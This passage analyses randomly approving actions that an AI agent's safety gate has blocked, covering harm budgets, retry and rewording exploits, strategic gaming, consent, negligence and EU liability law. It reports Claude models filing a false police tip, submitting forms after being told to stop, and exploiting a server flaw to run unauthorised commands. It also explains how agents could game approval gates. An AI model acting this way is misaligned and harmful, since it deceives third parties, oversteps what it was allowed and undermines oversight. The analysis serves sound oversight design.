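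Even a low rate of harm matters when the harm is large. If a severe harm costs €1 million, a rate of one in 1,000 means an expected loss of €1,000 per approval, and a rate of 3% means €30,000. A hundred harmless trials in a row could occur at either rate. A few dozen outcomes may show that a gate rejects too many actions, but sampling can't show that severe harm is rare enough. That assurance has to come from permissions, spending limits and backups that prevent severe harm.

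### A false tip to the police

Those limits depend on someone judging the stakes correctly, and developers may judge them differently from the people affected. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking actions on real websites that they should not have taken. None of these actions was part of a sampling scheme.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model filled in the police tip form. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model claimed in its message to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*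 notes that the page didn't describe a suspect.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Whoever wrote the list apparently considered several kinds of harm, but not the harm of giving investigators false information. A rule against affecting people outside the test would have covered this case even if no one had foreseen it.

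The false tip that Claude submitted to a police department went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and that Claude seemed to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The department agrees that its safeguards limited the effect, but says this doesn't make it less serious to present invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a killing. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department says that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

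The two sides disagree mostly because Anthropic assessed what happened, while the police also object to what the model did and what it might have led to. The damage was small partly because of a spam filter and a review process that belonged to the police. An overseer who recorded this outcome as harmless would be crediting the agent for precautions that others took.

The tip also fails the early-visibility test, because Anthropic took 72 days to discover it. The model submitted it on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the tip had reached investigators, they could have spent more than two months unaware that the model had invented it.

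Other cases in Anthropic's investigation show that people and models can easily misjudge whether an action is final. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to stop before the last step but submitted several forms because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. An overseer who considered filling in forms reversible because the agent could still stop before submitting would have been wrong in both cases.

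In another evaluation, an error stopped Claude Mythos Preview from using a university's public analysis tool. The model found a script on the server that would return any file. It read the script's own code, found a flaw and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. Requesting a file from the public tool was a step towards running unauthorised commands on another institution's server, although the request seems harmless on its own.

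Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, new detection tools blocked all the reported cases in a test. But the test covered behaviour that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't measure how often the tools would miss new kinds of behaviour.

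An overseer who wants to sample actions on another organisation's systems should ask that organisation first and treat silence as a refusal. The organisation's staff may know about consequences that the overseer has missed, and they would have to deal with them.

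## What changes when the agent can respond to sampled approvals?

Even if every sampled action is low-stakes, an agent may respond to the sampling in ways that a loan applicant can't. A rejected applicant can apply again, but each application takes time, and the bank will probably recognise the name. An AI agent can repeat a blocked command within seconds, reword it or pass it to another agent. It may keep notes on which commands have worked. Its developers may train later versions on sessions in which sampling approved actions that would otherwise have been rejected, which could teach the agent to propose more of them.

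### Repeated attempts

Suppose the gate makes a new draw, with a 5% approval probability, every time the agent proposes a certain action. The chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Attempts | Chance of approval at 5% per attempt | Chance of approval at 1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Claude Code's limits of three blocks in a row and twenty in total wouldn't prevent such retries in runs with no user present, because Anthropic now lets the agent keep working after it reaches them. If each attempt gets a new random draw, an agent that keeps retrying would almost certainly get its action approved.

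Retries also distort the estimates and the harm budget. An overseer who planned for a 5% chance of harm from one bad action would face a 64% chance if the agent tried up to 20 times. If the overseer gave the outcome the usual weight of 20, that single action would count as about 13 actions on average (0.64 × 20 = 12.8). The actions the agent retried most would dominate the results.

An overseer can adapt Manapat's single draw per checkout session by fixing one draw for each combination of action and context. The system computes a number between 0 and 1 from a secret key and a description of the action and its context. The same description always gives the same number, and nobody can predict it without the key. The gate approves the action if the number is below the approval probability. If that probability is 5%, an agent that sends the same request twenty times gets the same answer each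 time, and its overall chance of approval stays at 5%.

The fixed number also helps when the approval probability changes between attempts. If it rises from 3% on the first request to 9% on the second because the second gets a lower risk score, the overall chance of approval is 9%, compared with about 12% if each request had a separate draw.

The overseer still has to decide what counts as the same context. If the description includes the session, each new session gets a new draw. If it leaves out the date, a folder that the gate blocked in January stays blocked in June, even if its contents have changed. A new draw every week gives a 93% chance of at least one approval over a year, even though it seems like a reasonable compromise.

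An approval should cover only one run of the action. Otherwise, an agent with a favourable number could issue the same refund again and again.

### Reworded requests

A fixed draw works only if the system recognises a repeated request. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses a push that has an option between the two words. If the draw depended on the command's exact text, each variant would get a new draw. An agent could get extra draws this way without trying to cheat, since programmers routinely try a different form of a command when the first one fails.

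The description should therefore cover the effect of the action, such as which files it would change or who would receive the message. Even then, an agent could ask to delete the 20 files in a folder one at a time instead of deleting the folder. If each request had its own 5% chance of approval, the chance of losing at least one file would be 64%. An agent could also send the data to the same server under a different name, or ask a second agent to do the work.

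Matching requests more broadly closes some of these gaps, but a new request may be a real improvement. For example, Claude Code's classifier blocks certain deletions when it can't determine which folder the command refers to, and the agent can clear the block by writing out the exact path. The gate should evaluate the new request on its merits and apply the old draw only if it rejects that request too. Broad matching then leaves the overseer with fewer independent trials but doesn't prevent the agent from finding a safer method.

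A stricter design makes one random draw per session, before the agent proposes anything. In 5% of sessions, the first eligible action that the gate rejects goes ahead, and every other rejection stands. Rewording a rejected action then can't raise the agent's chance of a sampled approval above 5% per session. However, the results represent only the first eligible rejection in each session, because later rejected actions are never approved through sampling. Someone who starts 20 sessions for one task would also get 20 draws, unless the system groups those sessions together.

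### When a random approval looks like permission

An approval can also affect later decisions. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change but hadn't mentioned overwriting the shared history. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern". It has tried changing the classifier's instructions but hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

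Sampled approvals would create more of this misleading evidence. A classifier that saw a risky command in the session's history might assume that the user had allowed it. Claude Code lets a company attach a note to a command's result for the classifier to read. An overseer could use this note to explain that the command was approved at random and that the approval doesn't authorise anything else. Anthropic already applies a similar limit to users' stated approvals, which cover one destructive action unless the user says they apply to future actions too.

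Sampled approvals can also affect the gate's settings. Claude Code has a setup command that drafts a list of trusted infrastructure, partly from the servers and storage locations in the agent's recent commands. If an action approved as part of the sample contacted an unfamiliar server, the draft could list that server as trusted. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole, so the mistake would be easy to miss.

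The damage can be greater if the overseer trains a model to predict which actions people want. Suppose reviewers would reject all 400 actions of one kind, but 20 of them run because they were sampled for approval. The model's predictions will depend on how the overseer handles those 20 in the training data.

| Treatment in the training data | Apparent share that reviewers approve |
|---|---|
| Use the original decisions and ignore the draws | 0% |
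| Count each sampled approval as one approval | 5% |
| Count each sampled approval 20 times and each blocked action once | 51% |
| Use only the actions that ran | 100% |

A weight of 20 is correct for estimating how many of the 400 actions would do harm, but not for estimating what reviewers want, because they gave the same answer for all 400.

Even the smaller error in the second row can matter near a cutoff. Suppose reviewers approve 44% of another kind of action, and the gate approves anything with a predicted approval rate above 50%. If the overseer samples 12.5% of the rejected actions and counts them as approvals, the apparent rate rises to 51%, even though the reviewers' judgments haven't changed. The gate would then start approving every action of this kind.

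The error can also build up over several rounds of training. A gate might approve actions at the rate its model predicts, then approve a 5% sample of the rest. For a kind of action that every reviewer rejects, the apparent approval rate would be 5% after one round, almost 10% after two and 64% after twenty, the same figures as for repeated attempts.

The log should therefore have separate entries for the original decision, the draw and the outcome. The outcome is evidence of whether the action did harm, but only the original decision is evidence of what people want. If good outcomes persuade the overseer to allow this kind of action, they should record that as a new decision.

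Training the agent itself raises a similar problem. Suppose a blocked action would save 20 minutes, and developers reward the agent for finishing quickly. Without sampling, proposing the action only wastes time. With a 5% chance of approval, proposing it saves time on average if a denial wastes less than about 63 seconds. Training would then favour trying the blocked action first. Developers can avoid this by leaving sessions with sampled approvals out of the training data, or by scoring them as if the action had stayed blocked.

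### Strategic apple tasting

An agent may also learn to make a bad action look acceptable. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies this problem in lending and hiring. One of its examples is a job applicant who adds keywords to a résumé in white text, so that only the screening software reads them.

In their model, a decision-maker announces a rule and a new applicant arrives. The applicant can change their recorded features by up to δ, and does so only if it will get them accepted. The decision-maker sees the altered features and learns the outcome only after accepting the applicant. The outcome depends on the original features, so the changes don't improve it.

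The method of Harris and colleagues raises the cutoff by the most an agent could gain from disguising an action. Suppose a gate gives each action a safety score, actions with a true score of at least 60 are worth approving, and rewording can add up to 10 points. The gate then sets its cutoff at 70. Rewording can't lift an action with a true score below 60 to the cutoff, but it can lift one with a true score of 65.

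The gate then learns only from actions that score above 70. Applicants in the model make only as much effort as they need to, so a disguised action would score exactly 70 and anything higher must be genuine. Harris and colleagues show that if the decision-maker learns from all the approved cases and a constant fraction of them are disguised, the standard estimate stays wrong however much data is collected.

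With this method, regret grows roughly as √T, even compared with the best rule for a world in which nobody disguises anything. But the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of features, because with more features, fewer cases are certain to be genuine. With δ at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, that factor is 32 for 10 features and about a million for 40. A gate that reads whole commands and conversations has far more than 40 features.

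Harris and colleagues also offer a method that accepts everyone for an initial period, when nobody has a reason to disguise anything, and then fixes a rule. It avoids the exponential factor, but regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2). For a million cases, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring other factors. An approval gate could hardly use this method because it would have to approve every harmful action during the initial period.

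The √T result also depends on applicants arriving at random, with every combination of features having some minimum chance of appearing. The decision-maker therefore sees a wide range of cases without trying to explore. If an opponent chooses the applicants, the bound for 10 features grows as T^(11/12), or about 316,000 for a million cases. *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback* (Zhao, Mao and Liang, 2025) allows for noisier outcomes and again gets a rate of about √T.

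Each applicant in Harris and colleagues' model appears once and cares only about that decision. An AI agent may make thousands of requests and adjust to the answers, so the model's guarantees don't carry over directly. But the model does show that disguising an action helps only if it raises the chance of approval. If every eligible action has the same approval probability, rewording one to lower its risk score doesn't improve its chance. If the probability falls as the score rises, as Stripe's does, rewording could raise an action's chance from 1% to 9%. An overseer who suspects gaming therefore has a reason to make approval probabilities vary less with the score, even though this gives less information for the same expected harm.

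### Retraining the gate as the agent adapts

A new gate can change which actions an agent proposes, and the overseer then retrains the gate on those actions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* studies this cycle. A prediction is performative if using it changes the population it describes, for example when people improve their credit scores because a lender relies on them.

If the decision-maker sees every outcome and people don't respond too strongly to the model, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, which is one that best fits the population it produces. Retraining on accepted cases alone can end far from the stable model, as in the paper's example of a model with one adjustable number.

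The researchers' remedy assigns each rejected case a range of possible success rates and trains the model against the worst case in that range. Suppose that, with all the outcomes, each retraining would reduce the distance to the stable model to at most a fraction η of what it was. If the missing outcomes shift each update by at most κ, the distance eventually falls to at most

κ / (1 − η).

If η is 0.5, the final distance is at most twice the shift from a single update, but it could be ten times that shift if people respond more strongly and η is 0.9. So the same gap in the data can do more damage when an agent adapts.

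The researchers narrow the ranges by assuming that similar cases have similar success rates and setting a number, L, that limits how fast the rate can change. They can't learn L from accepted cases alone, so in one experiment they accepted some simulated loan applicants at random to estimate it. The true value was 0.15. Their method, which is designed to overestimate L, gave an average of 0.46 from 200 random acceptances, 0.29 from 2,000 and 0.21 from 10,000. Using the estimate from 2,000 instead of the true value increased the average loss by only 0.001, but increased the distance to the stable model from 0.21 to 0.36.

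In the main simulation, the lender retrained its model 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round. Training on accepted applicants alone did worse than the new method, and adding the accepted applicants from earlier rounds made almost no difference.

The theory assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the population. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed cutoff can break this assumption. For example, moving a gate's cutoff by one point might lead an agent to switch from one command to another for every task.

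A stable model can also be far from the best one. If the gate always blocks a useful kind of action, an agent might stop proposing it. Sampling draws only from the actions an agent proposes, so it can't reveal these false rejections, and the gate would go uncorrected. An overseer could look for such rejections by comparing the agent's current proposals with those it made under an older or looser gate.

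### Agents that notice a trial

Because the system keeps its random draws secret, an agent can't base a proposal on the outcome of a draw. But after a sampled approval, it may notice that a command the gate usually blocks has run. It might then make a backup or check the command's output more carefully, and the trial would go better than an ordinary approval. Suppose 10% of trials do harm, but the rate would be 40% without the extra care. An overseer who loosened the gate based on the trials could see harm four times as often as expected.

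Some precautions make trials harder for the agent to notice. The gate can return the same message after every approval, and the system can calculate a draw for every request so that sampled ones don't take longer. The overseer should also keep the log, and any notes for the classifier, where the agent can't read them. Anthropic's study of paid testers used partial concealment of this kind.

An agent that has learned what the gate usually decides may still recognise a sampled approval as an exception and act differently. The overseer should therefore keep recording outcomes after loosening the gate. If harm is then much more common than it was in the trials, this may be the reason, and the overseer can tighten the gate again.

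### What to keep secret

An overseer might hide the sampling rate to make sampled approvals harder to exploit. If the gate makes a new draw for each attempt, an agent that knows the rate is 5% can work out that 20 attempts will probably be enough to get one approved. Knowing the rate is much less useful if the gate reuses the same draw when the agent tries again.

Hiding the gate's rule can make decisions worse. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each older rule counts γ times as much as the next newer one. In some cases, the decision-maker makes 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would with a public rule, or ten times as many if γ is 0.9. One reason is that applicants who guess the rule wrong may disguise themselves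 without benefiting, which makes it harder to tell what they were originally like. However, the decision-maker in this model uses no randomness and learns the right answer in every round, so the result doesn't directly apply to sampled approvals.

The overseer can publish the odds and keep only the individual draws secret. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies a decision-maker who publishes the odds of using each rule in a set, then secretly draws a rule for each case. The best random mixture is never less accurate than the best single rule, because the mixture can put all its weight on that rule. It is more accurate if even the best single rule makes mistakes and two equally good rules call for incompatible disguises. But the paper's applicants get only one attempt, and an agent that could retry could test one disguise after another.

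*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) considers an opponent who adapts to earlier decisions. When compared against a limited set of rules, a learner that randomises can still keep its regret growth to about √T, the same rate as without gaming.

Publishing the odds doesn't guarantee that the overseer will keep to them. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that the best balance between accuracy and the effort qualified applicants waste on gaming requires random acceptance, but that the decision-maker has a reason to abandon the announced odds. An overseer might stop sampling after a bad week, or pick only the draws that look safe. One safeguard is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret key used for the draws before the trials and release the key after they end. An auditor can then check the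 key against the fingerprint and recalculate every draw.

People who might be harmed need to know much more than the agent does. They can't meaningfully agree to the trials unless they know which kinds of action are eligible, the highest approval probability and the harm budget. They don't need to know in advance which actions are trials, and telling them might lead them to check those actions more carefully than usual. The overseer can tell them once the outcome is known, or immediately if something goes wrong and they could help limit the damage.

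The agent may read the same notice. In Claude Code, for example, both the agent and the classifier read the project's instruction file, so that file would be a poor place to announce the sampling rate. A contract or a settings page that the agent can't open would be better, but a determined agent might still infer the rate from its own record of approvals. The overseer should therefore test the sampling system with an agent that knows the rate and is told to get as many rejected actions through as it can.

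## Who answers for harm that was accepted on purpose?

Budgets, exclusions and secret draws make harm from sampled approvals smaller and rarer, but some will still cause harm. When an ordinary approval causes harm, the overseer can often say that nobody expected it. After a sampled approval, the log contains the gate's prediction of harm, the approval probability and the draw that let the action through, so the overseer has to explain why the action was allowed.

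The random draw is no excuse. It determines which person bears the risk, but the overseer decided beforehand that somebody would.

### Using people to get information

A sampled approval puts one person's files, money or time at risk to produce knowledge that mostly benefits others. Kantian philosophers hold that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means to someone else's end. Somebody who never agreed to the trial, and who may not even use the agent, seems a clear case of this. The trial is informative only because it might go badly, so the risk to that person is part of the method, even though the overseer doesn't want the harm.

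Medical researchers face a similar objection when they assign patients to treatments at random. Their usual answer is that nobody knows which treatment is better. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) point out in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that many ethicists would reject a trial that gave some patients a treatment already known to be inferior. A sampled approval looks like such a trial, because the gate has already classed the action as too risky.

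The overseer can reply that the gate's estimate is itself in doubt. This reply is convincing when an action is near the cutoff and has hardly ever been run. It becomes less convincing as outcomes accumulate. An overseer who keeps sampling to detect changes should be able to say what might have changed.

Sampling can also move risk onto outsiders. A gate protects people who have nothing to do with the agent, such as a customer who would otherwise receive a badly judged email. Sampling removes that protection from a few of them so that the company and its users get a more convenient gate.

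### The people a strict gate harms

False rejections harm people too. If a gate wrongly blocks a €30 refund, the customer waits for the money or never gets it. Nobody asked that customer for consent either. An overseer who lets every rejection stand is still choosing who bears the losses, and doesn't find out how large they are.

Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. This belief counts against running the trials, but less than it seems to, because the company itself installed the gate that blocks the refund. However, most false rejections only waste a few minutes or deny someone a small convenience, while a bad trial can destroy something the person already had. The argument for sampling is therefore much stronger when the gate withholds what people are owed than when it makes an agent's user find another way to do a task.

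It is also stronger when the same people share the risk and the benefit. Suppose a team of ten developers agrees to 29 trials that do €15 of damage each on average, for an expected loss of €435, or €43.50 per developer. If the results lead to a looser gate that saves each developer ten minutes a week, worth about €8.30, everyone can expect to be ahead after six weeks. If the gate has only an even chance of changing, it takes about ten and a half weeks. Every member of the team could reasonably accept this gamble before knowing whose files the draws will pick. A customer outside the team would not have this reason to agree.

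### Negligence and the cost of precautions

When one person's carelessness injures another, courts in many countries ask whether the first person took reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss.

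For a sampled approval, the obvious precaution is to leave the action blocked. In the earlier example, the action is equally likely to do €20 of good or €30 of harm. Blocking it gives up an expected benefit of €10 and avoids an expected loss of €15, so running it would be negligent. But learning the outcome was also worth about €32 in the one-step calculation. If a court counted that value, the burden of blocking would be about €42 and the trial would be reasonable.

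It is uncertain whether a court would count the knowledge gained from the sample as a benefit. The legal test weighs costs and benefits to everyone, and knowing more about how well an approval gate works is a real benefit. But the injured person could argue that the company gets most of that benefit and could have gained the knowledge some other way.

Courts can also apply the comparison to smaller precautions, so an overseer can be negligent in how they run a justified trial. Copying a folder before deleting it may cost a few cents of storage. If the copy would have avoided €15 of expected harm, failing to make it was careless, however valuable the trial was.

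### Juries and written risk analyses

Writing down these calculations may make things worse for an overseer who later faces a jury. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 Americans eligible for jury service a description of a car accident. The descriptions differed in whether and how the car company had analysed the risk beforehand. Participants awarded punitive damages, which punish a company beyond the cost of the injury, more often when the company had systematically compared risks with costs, even if its analysis was sound.

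The companies also did worse when they used a higher value for a human life in their calculations, as government agencies do. The higher number is supposed to make a company spend more on safety, but participants seem to have used it as a starting point for the award. An overseer who weights harm to outsiders nine times as heavily as the company's own gains could face the same problem.

Real cases prompted this research. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. Viscusi says the jury made the award partly because the company had explicitly compared the risk of burns with the cost of changing the design. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, finds the experimental result unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto. Ford had used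 such an analysis to decide against a safety change that cost $11 per car.

Explaining the reasoning to jurors may not be enough. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, describes a later experiment in which mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards. The size of the awards did vary with how the company's analysis was presented at trial. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, judges had more accurate beliefs about risk than jurors and were less inclined to demand zero risk.

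These experiments were surveys about serious road accidents, so they are an imperfect guide to how a real jury would treat a deleted folder. Jurors made their largest errors about unlikely but very large losses, and an overseer should never sample actions that risk such losses anyway. Viscusi treats the punishments as mistakes about efficiency, but the participants may have been objecting to a company deciding in private how much harm other people should bear. An overseer can address this objection by asking those people first and promising to pay for any damage.

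An overseer can't avoid the problem by keeping no record. Without the approval probabilities and the outcomes, the trials do harm and teach nothing.

### Do people object to experiments?

Public opinion gives some idea of who will object to sampled approvals and why, though it can't settle whether the approvals are right. Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety precautions that prevent infections. One group read that the director printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, another that the director put up a poster in every treatment room, and a third that the director assigned patients at random to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

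The researchers also coded participants' comments in four of the studies. Of those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people in it. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy for everyone made that complaint, although those stories didn't mention consent either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that such results can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. If a dessert contains one or the other at random, 60% of people will object to it, twice as many as object to either ingredient alone. The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and the policy each person likes less. Participants had rated only one option each, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this comparison by pairing ratings from different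 people. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the less-liked policy averaged 3.44 and the experiment 3.48.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment without objecting to either policy. But opinions were divided, with 44% ranking the experiment worst and 37% ranking it best.

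A third group changed the wording, offered more ways to respond and recruited people in several countries. They found experiment aversion in only one of seven studies, an exact repetition of an earlier study, as Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the group changed too many things at once to show which change mattered, and that some of its measures did show aversion. The effect seems to be real in some settings and to depend heavily on how the experiment is described.

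An overseer can expect more resistance than any of these studies found. The researchers chose policies that people mostly approved of, whereas a sampled approval lets through an action that the gate rated too dangerous. Someone who doesn't mind experiments could still object to that action. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that an organisation can make experiments acceptable by leaving objectionable policies out of them. For an approval gate, that would mean sampling only actions that the people affected would accept.

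People may also support an experiment that they don't consider the most moral option. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about ways to get more low-income households to use vouchers for efficient refrigerators. 39% called a randomised experiment the most morally appropriate choice, but 61% said they would choose it if the decision were theirs. In a second study, each participant's answer had a chance of determining what happened to 200 real households, and 72% chose the experiment. So did 67% of 75 officials and welfare workers.

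Those participants could earn money later by predicting the results, so they had a reason to want the information. More importantly, they were deciding for other people. Their answers suggest that a company's managers will often approve of sampling, but not that its customers would agree to take part.

### What European law and research ethics require

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. According to the industry federation Leaseurope (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

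From then on, organisations that use a high-risk system will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Better Regulation's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. Someone who approves a harm budget but can't stop the trials would hardly have that authority. A coding agent that deletes build files is probably not a high-risk system, so the organisation using it may have no such duty even after 2027.

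The Act also lets developers test some high-risk systems on real people before selling the systems. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, lists those people's informed consent among the safeguards. The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends such testing to high-risk systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules. For some of those products, each country decides whether to allow the tests. A country that allows them must adopt detailed rules that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and notify the European Commission before using those rules. These provisions concern systems on their way to market, so they may not cover random approvals involving an agent already in use. Even so, an overseer who samples without consent would fall short of what the EU expects of developers who run tests.

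A different law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. As under the old rules, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anybody was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the new directive extends these rules to software, including cloud services, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

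A person who loses data because of a sampled approval could argue that a product which randomly overrides its own safety check is defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), courts will now also consider whether a product can keep learning after its release. The directive covers the destruction of data and, according to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*, the cost of recovering it.

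But many losses from sampled approvals would fall outside it. Only natural persons can claim, so a company can't claim for the loss of its customer database. Losses of data used for work aren't covered either. A company that switches on sampling for its own staff is probably not a manufacturer, although it might become one if it substantially modified the agent and then sold it.

Under these rules, a court can order a company to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. If the company doesn't comply, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. An overseer in Europe who destroys the log of draws to avoid embarrassment may therefore lose the case. People have three years to claim after they learn of the damage, and usually ten years at most, so an overseer whose trials could affect consumers should keep the log for about ten years.

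EU countries have been slow to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had done so by June 2026. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The UK's Law Commission is consulting on a similar change until January 2027. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability. Most other claims still fall under national law, where it can be difficult to prove who was responsible for an AI system's mistake, as Micallef Grimaud explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

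The minimal-risk standard in research ethics may seem to suit sampled approvals. Under US federal rules, a study poses minimal risk if the harm it might do is no more likely and no more serious than what people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Ethics boards can waive consent for some minimal-risk studies, and Meyer and colleagues note that trials comparing approved drugs do not always require it. Companies that test web pages seldom ask for consent. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users rarely know about such tests, and suggests informing them afterwards if telling them earlier would distort the results.

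A sampled approval does not easily meet the standard. In the weekly example, 60 of 9,600 ordinary approvals do harm, or about 0.6%. If between 10% and 60% of sampled approvals do harm, they are 16 to 96 times as likely to do harm as the agent's usual actions. Their risks can be comparable to those of daily life only if the possible harm is small. Losing ten minutes to restore a file is an ordinary annoyance at work, so a trial that can do nothing worse might qualify. An overseer can't use the same reasoning to approve a trial that could do serious harm, even if that harm is unlikely.

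### Can users agree in advance?

Asking people before every trial would reveal which actions are trials and bring back the prompts that the gate is meant to replace. Users could instead write standing rules about what an agent may do.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and related chores. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending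 or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

The 35 people in the third group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Participants may have avoided firm answers because the categories were broad and included both useful and unwanted actions. That can't be the whole explanation, because 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for reading private data, even though every attempt to do so in the simulation went beyond the user's request.

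None of the three answers clearly authorises a sampled approval. A user who chooses "never" has refused. A user who chooses "ask" wants to make the decision personally, and a secret draw would take that decision away. "Allow" comes closest, because a gate that blocks such an action is stricter than the user wanted, but only 7% of the rules were "allow". An overseer therefore needs to ask users separately about random trials. Yan didn't offer that option, so we can't learn from the study how many people would accept it.

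The rules also protected people less than expected. Participants who had written rules blocked a share of the unwanted actions that was 20 percentage points lower than among those who decided everything as it came up. Their share was also 14.5 points lower than in the group with the model, though this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the damage came through the "ask" rules. Participants with rules approved 67% of the unwanted actions the system returned to them, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran.

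Yan does not establish why participants approved more. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already made the important decisions. If agreeing to a harm budget has a similar effect, people may check the agent's work less carefully afterwards and notice the harm later. They couldn't rely on their own sense of security to alert them, because participants reported feeling equally in control whichever system they used.

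The study was short and put nobody's real money or data at risk. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the people assigned at random gave similar results.

Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This would let someone veto a sampled approval without answering a prompt for every action. However, users would cancel the trials they knew to be harmful, so the trials that ran would have better outcomes than the canceled ones would have had. The overseer would have to record each canceled action and treat its outcome as unknown. This makes the results less informative, but that seems acceptable in exchange for the veto.

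Even a clear refusal needs reliable enforcement. Yan built a system that uses a language model to sort tools into categories, and it would have let 14% of the tools in a forbidden category past a "never" rule. An overseer can't rely on such a model to keep a person's files out of the sample, so a fixed list of excluded folders and accounts is safer.

### Dividing the duties

A workable scheme assigns each duty to a person or organisation that can carry it out, and keeps a record that an outsider can check.

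| Duty | Who has it | What the record needs to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the harm budget and choosing eligible actions | The overseer, together with someone chosen by the people at risk | Both names, the limits and the reasons |
| Consenting | Everyone who could bear a loss | The notice they read, and the date of each agreement or withdrawal |
| Informing people | The overseer | The notice before the trials and each message after a loss |
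| Compensating | The organisation that runs the agent | The loss, the payment and the date |
| Stopping the trials | Anyone, for their own files; a named person outside the overseer's team, for the whole scheme | Who stopped them, why, and who allowed a restart |
| Using the results | The overseer | Each change to the gate, or the reason for leaving it alone |

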